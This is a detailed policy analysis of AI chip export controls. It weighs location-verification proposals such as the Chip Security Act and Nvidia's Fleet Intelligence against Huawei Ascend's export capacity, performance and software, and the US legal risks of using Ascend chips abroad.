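In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also questions whether the checks would work, arguing that the bill doesn't match how chips are built, deployed and moved. Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. He said that when technical safeguards came up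 in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that "they never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster was recalling an unrecorded conversation in support of his own bill, which would be weak evidence by itself. But AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia had also acknowledged that a system that sends "limited telemetry", including location, was technically feasible. Nvidia has since put such a system into service, so "potentially infeasible" is now hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer if it means untested against determined smugglers, since most operators who adopted Nvidia's tool did so by choice and had no reason to fool it.

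### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional, free service. It lets an operator see its GPUs across all its sites, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The service uses server readings and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

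On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The company says this is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A few large data centres could hold that many, and smugglers are thought to have taken more than four times as many into China in two years. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to an operator that refused.

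The announcement mentions only neoclouds, so it does not obviously apply to a ministry that builds its own computing centre. This matters to the market-share argument because neoclouds have many tenants whose software uses CUDA and would find it expensive to switch to Ascend, while a sovereign AI project with one or two programs could switch more easily. Nvidia has so far imposed its check on customers who are relatively unlikely to leave because of it.

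### What leaves the buyer's site

The information that a buyer gives up depends on the method:

| Method | What leaves the site | Who is likely to see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | A count of the chips and their serial numbers | The inspectors and whoever sent them |
| Company declaration | A signed statement of where the chips are | The exporter or BIS |
| Location signal | The chip's signed identity and the timing of its reply | Whoever runs the landmarks, and BIS if the check fails |
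| Fleet Intelligence | Identity, health readings and evidence of location | The operator, BIS in an audit, and presumably Nvidia |

None of these methods needs the data the chip is processing, such as a hospital's patient records or a bank's model, and the signed reply doesn't contain it. Transformer notes that delay-based tracking doesn't reveal exact locations either.

Control over the landmarks is more delicate. If Nvidia ran them, it would be checking its own customers and might be reluctant to report a large one. If BIS ran them, foreign governments would be connecting their data centres to an American enforcement agency. CSET recommended a third party certified by BIS, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. A foreign ministry might accept that more easily, especially if the third party were not American, although BIS would still choose who qualified.

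It is also unclear how much Fleet Intelligence data BIS will receive outside audits. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government. Senators worried about smuggling would probably welcome that, but foreign buyers might want to know what information he meant.

### Cost and downtime

The direct cost of location checks looks small. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $10 each. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 apiece, so the check would add about 0.04% to the price.

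CSET was less optimistic and called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its preferred system includes inspectors, who may account for much of the difference. Even ten times the IAPS estimate would be only 0.4% of the price of a chip, and the buyer might not have to pay it. On any plausible estimate, the check would cost less than converting software to Ascend.

Staff time is a more realistic complaint. Operators have to install the software, keep the network route short enough to pass the check, and explain failures. This may be more of a nuisance for a small university with 200 chips than for a neocloud that already has a compliance department.

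The check shouldn't interrupt work, because the challenge and signed reply are tiny messages. Installing new firmware may mean restarting servers, but operators already do this for ordinary updates. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that the necessary change would not be much work for Nvidia, because the chips already have the communication hardware.

A broken connection would not stop the chips either. Under the committee's version of the Act, it could lead to a report to BIS, but only after a reasonable time for repairs. The report might still seriously affect the buyer if BIS then held up its next order. Officials haven't yet said what a reasonable time is, which matters to a country with one unreliable undersea cable.

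Some military and intelligence computers have no outside connection, so they cannot send a location signal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says periodic on-site audits would cover them. Audits would solve the technical problem, but the governments most anxious to keep a data centre offline are also likely to be the least willing to admit inspectors.

### Confidentiality

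A buyer may accept that the check doesn't expose its data but still object to revealing how many chips it has. The size of a defence ministry's computing centre is worth keeping secret, and so is how fast a company is expanding. Fleet Intelligence's health readings could reveal a little more, such as when the machines are busy.

Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, Martin reports, so a buyer's engineers can read the published code to see what the software collects. They can't inspect the chip's firmware in the same way.

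Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less revealing method, in which chips regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group together. An outsider would learn that the machines were still together, but not exactly where they were. That may suit a secretive buyer, but it would be less useful to BIS because a smuggler with enough transport could still move the whole group.

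The confidentiality objection is strongest where the buyer distrusts the American government. Nvidia already knows roughly how many chips a commercial cloud in Thailand has, because the cloud bought them from Nvidia or a reseller. The location check adds proof that the chips are still there. A state that sees the United States as a possible adversary has more to fear from a continuing record of its computing power, and no technical design will remove that worry entirely.

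### Fear of remote disablement

China made the best-known accusation that Nvidia chips contain hidden controls. In the summer of 2025, its regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulators, citing unnamed American AI experts, said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Their statement also mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking on exported chips.

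Nvidia replied in English and Chinese that its products had no kill switches, backdoors (hidden means of access) or spyware. It also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware-level tracking or disabling features, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Unnamed experts are weak evidence, and Beijing had its own reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia, since it was promoting domestic chips. Nvidia's denial also comes from an interested party. But the company was unhelpful to its foreign customers when it criticised tracking and disablement together, because this made them sound like the same thing. Four months later, it announced its own tracking product. The product is software that the customer installs, which differs materially from a mechanism built into the hardware,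 although a neocloud that must install it to buy chips may not care much.

Technically, a chip can prove its identity and answer a landmark's timed challenge without giving anyone the power to disable it. Disabling it would require additional code that accepts a shutdown command or stops the chip from working when permission is missing.

Under a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside an approved area.) The clause prevents officials from using this Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't prevent Nvidia from adding one or Congress from requiring one in another law. The bill's supporters cite its text as reassurance, and the fund overstates the clause when it concludes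 that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

The Chip Security Act contains no kill switch, but another law could realistically add something fairly close to one. Foster, the act's co-sponsor, told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from booting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year to require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with verification before a chip could connect, Newsroom America reports.

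Foster's proposal may never pass, and Congress could pass it whether or not chips already had location checks. But a network of landmarks and suitable firmware would make the proposal easier to implement. Because nobody in Washington can guarantee what American law will be in 2031, a sovereign AI project that expects to use its chips for five years has to consider how the law might change by then.

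A buyer of Huawei's chips also has to trust its supplier. Ascend chips run firmware that the buyer didn't write and can't fully inspect, and Huawei answers to Beijing. Ascend therefore carries some risk of remote control, as Western chips do, though a government may reasonably prefer either risk to the other for political reasons.

### Whether checks could win sales

The market-share argument assumes that a check only burdens the buyer. A check would also benefit buyers if accepting it got them more chips or got them chips sooner.

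In June 2026, a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill (Perlo, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, NBC News, 2026). They argued that better verification would bring higher sales, faster export approvals, access to new markets and larger contracts, according to a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). The companies acknowledged in the letter that they would profit, since they develop the tracking technology.

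Their reasoning is still plausible, because delay is expensive. Suppose a neocloud plans to rent out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each. It loses about $1.4 million in rental income for every month it waits for a licence, which is more than IAPS's estimate for running a location system for several years. Such a company should be glad to accept the check if it shortens the wait by even a few weeks.

BIS's Diffusion Rule would have given a larger chip allowance to companies that became "National Validated End Users". According to rebuilding.tech, applicants would have had to be able to verify that chips had not left the country, and BIS named delay-based location verification as one way to do so. Rebuilding.tech proposes making more export access conditional in this way. CSIS's critique of the rule also called for larger allocations and automated monitoring.

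But BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many companies would have taken the offer. The Chip Security Act is vaguer. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, Representative Bill Huizenga's proposal to add the act to the 2025 defence bill, states that the United States could "foster goodwill" by providing allies and partners with advanced computing. That statement expresses an opinion of Congress and gives no buyer a right to a faster licence. Nvidia's November requirement also came without a promise of quicker approval.

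BIS would have reason to be cautious about such a promise. A location check can show whether chips have been smuggled out of Malaysia, but not whether a Chinese company is renting them there. If officials are worried about both, an applicant would also have to provide good evidence about its tenants. The bargain would work best for a buyer that uses all its chips itself, such as a hospital network or a national weather service, because it has no tenants.

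### What buyers have said

No third-country buyer is known to have refused Western chips because of location checks or attestation. Coverage of the Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence contains no such refusal, and no survey or tender in which the checks counted against a Western supplier. The closest case is the complaint about the H20 from China, which is not a third country.

This is weak evidence that buyers don't mind the checks. The Act is not law, and Nvidia announced its requirement only days ago, without a starting date, so few customers have had to choose between accepting a compulsory check and buying elsewhere. A ministry that disliked the checks might also publicly cite another reason, such as price.

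The most direct comment from the region comes from a seller, Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts. The American company supplies Nvidia systems and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" and that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He objected mainly to the new licence requirements and was much more positive about Fleet Intelligence. If promising to install it would help his customers get approval, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

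## How many Ascend chips Huawei can export, and how well they perform

A buyer who dislikes American conditions can switch to Huawei only if Huawei has chips to sell. At Huawei's annual conference in September 2026, a journalist asked Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, whether it would take its newest AI system to other countries. Xu said Huawei could not meet demand even in China and had no plans to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way", according to the company's summary of the session in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). He added that demand was very strong in several countries and that Huawei was running tests and supplying them with some chips, "but the volume is quite limited".

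Companies rarely tell foreign customers that they can't supply them, so the answer is probably honest. Taken literally, it means Huawei has no exportable surplus, that is, no chips left over after meeting Chinese demand. Huawei may still export some, because a showcase project in a friendly country could be worth more to it, or to the Chinese government, than another order from Alibaba.

### Chip factories and memory

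Each Ascend chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that feeds them data. Huawei has trouble getting enough of either.

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC makes most of Huawei's AI chips and has to use older machines. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about twice as many.

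Older machines also make it harder to get a good yield, which is the share of dies that work. If defects land at random, the yield is roughly

*yield* = exp(−*A* × *d*),

where *A* is the area of the die and *d* is the average number of defects per unit of area. Take an invented rate of 0.3 defects per square centimetre. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 6.65 square centimetres, and 14% of such dies would work. The newer 950 series has two dies of about 4 square centimetres, and 30% of those would work. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the dies smaller. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

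It is less clear whether SMIC has enough factory capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected capacity to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, because millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that dies are cut from). It put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. But *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that a Maybank analyst said in November 2026 that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity. SMIC also has other customers for its best production lines, including Huawei's own phone business and Cambricon, a rival Chinese designer that hoped to make 500,000 AI chips this year.

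Memory is the tighter limit. Top AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI calculates that these stacks were enough for one to two million Ascends and expects them to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on smuggling and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT, which are only starting to make HBM in quantity.

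Huawei has adapted by splitting the 950 series into the 950DT, which has fast memory, and the 950PR, which has slower memory that is easier to obtain. Huawei calls both types of memory "proprietary HBMs", but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to the memory used in phones. Its evidence is the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

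### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* says Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* says Bloomberg's analysts expected the extra chips to ease shortages at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, so they were not thinking of foreign buyers.

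Epoch AI's newer estimates are 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 estimate is four times the 200,000 that Commerce had announced. Commerce may have left out chips with foreign parts, since a teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory. Even so, American officials who used Commerce's figure to dismiss Huawei as a competitor were probably understating its output.

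To reach 1.5 million, Epoch AI added up what each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

The total equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year equal about 23 million.

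The estimate for 2026 may be too high. Xu said in September that the supply of 950PRs was "not very big" and that Huawei would start supplying the 950DT in large numbers only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so some of the 320,000 950DTs may not arrive until 2027. But a high estimate is useful for working out the most Huawei could export.

Huawei's output may not grow much after its foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out. Using only Chinese HBM, it would make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, barely more than it makes now. It could make more by smuggling in memory or by producing more chips like the 950PR that don't need HBM.

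### Demand in China

Huawei had sold out of the 910C in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, bought 160,000 Huawei AI chips, according to a headline linked from HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). That is more than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Yet the Maybank analyst said in November that DeepSeek was among the buyers waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

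Demand could grow much further. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, said at the September session that six or seven Chinese laboratories would be training very large models over the next two years and would need infrastructure on the scale of Huawei's planned cluster of 256,000 processors. Six of those clusters would use about 1.5 million chips, which is Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

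The American rule of November 2026 will probably add to the queue for Ascend chips. Kok and colleagues report that, before the rule took effect, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms would have access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in overseas data centres by the end of the year. If a quarter of that work moved back to China and onto Ascend, it would take up more than a quarter of Huawei's annual output. Investors seem to expect such a shift. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in Ascend suppliers rose sharply in late November.

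The rule may give Malaysian operators a reason to consider Huawei's chips, but it also increases Chinese customers' demand for them.

### The Council on Foreign Relations comparison

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's chips using the product roadmaps that both companies had released that year. The comparison covered the best chip that each company sold or planned to sell in the first half of each year from 2023 to 2029, measured by memory bandwidth and by TPP, the measure that American regulators use. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's by TPP, and the gap would reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027.

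McGuire then multiplied each chip's performance by estimated production. McGuire assumed Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026 in the main case, and twice as many each year in a more aggressive case. Nvidia's estimated output started at 4.5 million chips and grew by half each year. For 2026, Huawei's total computing power came to less than 3% of Nvidia's in the main case and about 4% in the aggressive one.

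McGuire's article argued against selling H200s to China, which gave McGuire a reason to emphasize Huawei's weakness, but a year later its performance figures have held up well. McGuire correctly predicted that the 950 series would be less powerful than the 910C it followed, which is unusual for a new chip. By TPP, a 950 is worth about half an H100, while a 910C is worth about 0.8. The 910C does worse in use than its TPP suggests. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100.

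Epoch AI projects a gap of 17.5 times for 2027, and Huawei's advertising supports a similar figure. In 2025 Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of 8,192 Ascends, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, according to Zhang (2025). The NVL144 has 72 Rubin chips (the 144 in its name counts the two dies in each chip). Huawei was therefore planning to use 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the performance, which makes each Rubin equal to about 17 Ascends.

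McGuire was less accurate about production. McGuire described the aggressive case for 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but it matches Epoch AI's current estimate of 800,000 chips. This hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia, because Nvidia makes so much more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will be just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its uncertainty range.

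McGuire expected Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to launch a version called the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Some of Nvidia's most powerful 2027 systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028. If both new schedules hold, the gap may be smaller than seventeenfold for part of 2027, though still very large.

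### An upper bound on exports

Nobody has published a count of Ascend exports, but we can estimate how large they might be by assuming that Huawei sends 5% of its output abroad. That share is probably high, because Huawei has a waiting list of more than a year at home.

Under the 2025 plan for 600,000 910Cs, Huawei would export 30,000 chips. At McGuire's ratio of five Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip, these would match the performance of about 6,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

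With Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, exports would be 75,000 chips. Many of these would be 950s, which are weaker than the 910C, so the 75,000 chips would equal only about 44,000 H100s. A GB300, Nvidia's top chip at the time of McGuire's article, equals about 3.8 H100s, so Huawei's exports for the year would equal about 11,500 GB300s.

For comparison, the United States planned to sell 35,000 GB300s to the United Arab Emirates alone. Huawei's exports to all third countries combined would provide about a third of the computing power of that order. To match it, Huawei would have to export about 15% of its output, or 226,000 chips. McGuire thought it unlikely that China would spare any of its scarce chips for data centres abroad. Xu's remarks show that this was slightly too strong.

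The bound also limits *S*, the sales that location checks could lose to Huawei. In units of 1,000 H100s, *S* could be at most about 44 a year, and would reach that only if every exported Ascend replaced a Western chip because of the checks. Smugglers take an estimated 225,000 chips into China each year. If those chips average the computing power of an H100, checks that stopped a fifth of them would keep as much computing power out of China as Huawei could sell to the rest of the world. Someone who puts *w* well above 1 could still object to the checks, but would have to explain why such a small volume of sales is so important.

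Even if Huawei exports few Ascend chips in total, it can still supply small buyers. The 2,008 Ascends in a Chinese offer to Egypt, for instance, are about 0.13% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Huawei could fill dozens of orders that size and remain a minor supplier worldwide, so the limit on its exports is much stronger evidence against large-scale switching to Ascend than against symbolic projects.

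### Whether large clusters make up for weaker chips

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told state media in June 2025 that the company's individual chips were a generation behind American ones, but that ways of packaging chips together could help close the gap, according to Fortune (2025). Xu described the strategy as "supernode + cluster" computing using the manufacturing processes available in China, as quoted in The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025).

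A supernode joins many chips with connections fast enough for them to work as one computer. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 chips in one rack. By TPP, the Huawei system equals about 300 H100s, and an NVL72 with GB300s equals about 270. The Huawei system also has about twice the total memory bandwidth. Huawei can therefore match an NVL72 in these specifications, but it needs more than five times as many chips and much more floor space.

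The larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD is harder to judge. In an NVL72, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in layers: 64 to a rack, 16 racks to a group, and eight groups to a system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested, so software has to keep most of the traffic local. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth figures that would show how well this works.

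The design suits "mixture-of-experts" models, a popular kind of model that has many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip less to store and compute. The messages between chips are frequent but very short, so limited bandwidth matters less.

More efficient models also reduce the number of chips a buyer needs. Epoch AI points out that the same improvements help Nvidia's customers, which is relevant to who will lead in AI but matters less to a health ministry that wants a chatbot for its clinics. A gap of seven or seventeen times may not matter to the ministry if the slower system is fast enough for its purposes.

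But clusters don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make, and they use up the supply faster because each system needs more chips. The 75,000 Ascends in the bound would fill about 195 CloudMatrix systems or nine full Atlas 950 SuperPoDs.

### Chips, prices and power

A foreign buyer in late 2026 can consider three main Ascend chips, although Huawei may not offer all of them. The specifications below come from Epoch AI, and the prices are asking prices that Reuters reported in September, as cited in Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). The prices are for complete cards sold in China.

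| Chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth | Approximate price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 3.2 TB/s | Not reported |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s | $11,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 TB/s | $35,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 | 8 TB/s | $40,000 |

The price of the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, partly because memory had become more expensive. This weakens the case that Ascend is the cheap option. Epoch AI had guessed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would match the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar but offer less than a third of its arithmetic per dollar. At $35,000, the 950DT offers a little over half the B300's bandwidth per dollar and about a sixth of its arithmetic per dollar. The 950PR is better value than the 950DT, with about half the B300's arithmetic per dollar.

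However, few foreign governments would pay the list price in cash. Chinese state banks have long lent money to foreign buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment, and similar loans could make an expensive system affordable. McGuire thought subsidised data centres could appeal to developing countries, but only if China had enough chips to export without slowing its own projects.

Large clusters also use a lot of electricity, which IEEE ComSoc names as a weakness of Huawei's approach. The connections alone use a good deal of it. Huawei says that new optical parts in its Ascend 960 system will save more than 550 kilowatts compared with conventional ones. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $480,000 a year per system, a saving that buyers of the current generation won't get. High electricity use may not matter much to a Gulf state with cheap power, but it would be a serious problem where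 electricity is expensive or unreliable.

### Software, installation and support

The buyer also gets Huawei's software, CANN, which came out in 2018, 11 years after Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI considers CANN still years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Few foreign customers have engineers as good as DeepSeek's or could expect as much help from Huawei.

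DeepSeek has since made switching to Ascend easier. On 30 September 2026 it published a set of software components for Ascend. One of them, TileKernels, lets programmers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Another, DeepGEMM-Ascend, multiplies large grids of numbers and keeps the commands from DeepSeek's Nvidia version. Huxiu cautions that developers still can't move a whole model with one click, because they have to tune it for speed and test that it runs reliably. But the code is public, so other buyers can reuse it.

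AI may reduce the work further. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that rapid progress in AI could weaken barriers such as CUDA. That seems plausible, because AI systems are good at writing and checking code.

Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its customers and partners have trained more than 40 models on its systems. Xu called training tests on the 950DT "pretty good". Both claims come from Huawei, and many of the 40 models may be small, but they suggest that the R2 failure no longer fairly represents everything Ascend can do.

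Foreign customers will probably start with a Chinese model that already runs on Ascend. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models, and in 2025 Huawei said it would do the same with its Pangu models. A ministry can then buy the chips, the model and the installation as one package.

Support could be harder to expand than sales. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, but its AI chip platform has only 5,270 active developers a month, AsiaOne reports. A customer in Brazil whose system fails can't easily hire a local engineer who knows CANN, so it will depend on Huawei to send one. Huxiu makes a similar point about China, arguing that if every new project needs Huawei's own staff, the burden grows with each sale. Huawei has engineers in many developing countries because it builds their phone networks. They could handle power, cooling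 and cabling, but they probably couldn't fix a slow routine inside a language model.

### Renting Ascend chips through Huawei Cloud

A foreign customer can use Ascend chips without importing any. Huawei Cloud rents out computing power over the internet, so a company in Nairobi could run a model on chips that stay in China. It would not have to pay for a data centre or hire anyone to maintain the hardware, and it could stop after a month if the results were poor.

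Distance would be a minor problem for most uses. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel 7,000 km through optical fibre and back, a delay that a chatbot user would barely notice. The bigger problem is that the customer's data would leave the country. That would defeat the purpose of a sovereign AI project, and a bank or hospital might not be allowed to send its data abroad. Huawei could solve this by putting Ascend chips in its data centres abroad, but then it would have to export them. As of December 2025, McGuire had found no evidence of a large AI chip cluster in any data centre that a Chinese company owned and operated outside China.

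Renting doesn't ease the shortage either, because a chip in Guizhou that serves a customer in Nairobi can't serve DeepSeek at the same time. The bound of 44,000 H100 equivalents therefore applies reasonably well to exported and rented chips together, if Huawei is willing to give up 5% of its output in total. Renting does let Huawei spread its supply across more customers. It could give 1,000 foreign companies access to a few chips each for a trial, and some of their programmers would learn CANN. That might matter more to the market-share argument than one large sale to a government whose staff only run a finished model.

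### What Ascend systems can and cannot do well

Ascend chips are best at running trained models. A model runs in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has to read the model from memory again for each token, so decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

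A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a single 950PR. The chip reads memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 23 times a second and generate at most 23 tokens a second for one user. The limit would be 57 for the 950DT and about 114 for a B300. All three are faster than most people read. In practice, operators serve many users at once by using each pass through memory for all of them, which makes the B300's much greater computing power a bigger advantage.

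Ascend should therefore be adequate for a government that wants to translate documents, answer citizens' questions or search its archives with one or two open models. It should also suit recommendation systems for online shops and video sites, which Huawei designed the 950PR to run. Adapting an existing model to a local language is more demanding because it involves some training, but it is probably feasible on a few hundred chips if the model already has a well-tested Ascend version.

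Ascend chips are a poor fit for a commercial cloud because its tenants have programs written in CUDA. They are also a poor fit for a research institute that tries new methods every week, because the latest code usually comes out for Nvidia chips first. Training a leading model from scratch would be the hardest use. Huawei is building a cluster of 256,000 cards in China for that purpose, which is more than three times the number of chips in the generous estimate of its total exports.

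## The legal risk of using Ascend chips outside China

The US government holds that almost anyone who uses an Ascend chip without BIS permission may be breaking American export law. It takes this position even when the buyer and seller are both foreign and the chip has never entered the United States.

### How American law reaches a Chinese chip

The claim starts from the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign products based on the tools used to make them. Other American export rules often depend on what is inside a product, so they may not cover a foreign product with only a small share of American parts. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a foreign-made item has needed a licence since August 2020 if the factory relies on equipment derived from certain American technology and the seller knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal. Equipment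 counts if it is used in any stage of production, including testing.

Even large companies get this wrong. The order concerns the German engineering group Bosch, whose trade staff confused the two tests and told colleagues that products with less than 25% American content were unaffected. Bosch made most of the sensors in question in Germany, on machines from another non-American company, but those machines were products of American technology.

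The same reasoning applies to an Ascend chip. Huawei, which is on the Entity List, sends its design files to a chipmaker such as SMIC. The chipmaker makes the chip on equipment that the rule covers and delivers it to Huawei. BIS believes that the transfer of the files, the delivery of the chip and Huawei's part in the deal probably required a licence. If a licence was required and nobody obtained one, the violation of American law occurred before the chip left China.

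General Prohibition 10 extends the legal risk to the buyer, somewhat like the law against handling stolen goods. A person who knows that an item is connected to an export violation may not buy, finance, store, use, lend, transport or service it. Even negotiating to do these things can be an offence. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), by Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, explains that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation.

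For a long time, the prohibition mattered mainly to companies that had discovered their own mistakes and had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave them a waiver. BIS began using it more aggressively in March 2022, when it started publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of its rules. After that, nobody who serviced a listed plane could plausibly claim not to know about the apparent breach. BIS said the list effectively grounded those planes from international flights out of Russia.

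### The guidance of 13 May 2025

BIS applied the same method to chips in May 2025. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and presumes that the prohibition applies to them. Because BIS has announced that the chips were probably made illegally, a buyer has the "knowledge" that the prohibition requires. Lichtenbaum interprets this to mean that a company may be liable if it can't show that BIS authorised the chip's production.

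BIS addressed the warning to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". The possible penalties are imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, the last of which bars a company from trading in goods under American export control. BIS told buyers to confirm with their supplier, before doing anything with the chips, that the necessary permissions existed. It made one exception, for people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

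The law firm Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains that a buyer can't use the standing exemptions that cover some other chip exports, because General Prohibition 10 needs its own waiver. So the buyer is supposed to have American permission, even though Huawei ships Ascend chips without an American licence.

The guidance doesn't mention renting, but the prohibition covers use. A company in Nairobi that runs a model on Ascend chips through Huawei Cloud arguably "uses" them, even though it doesn't own them.

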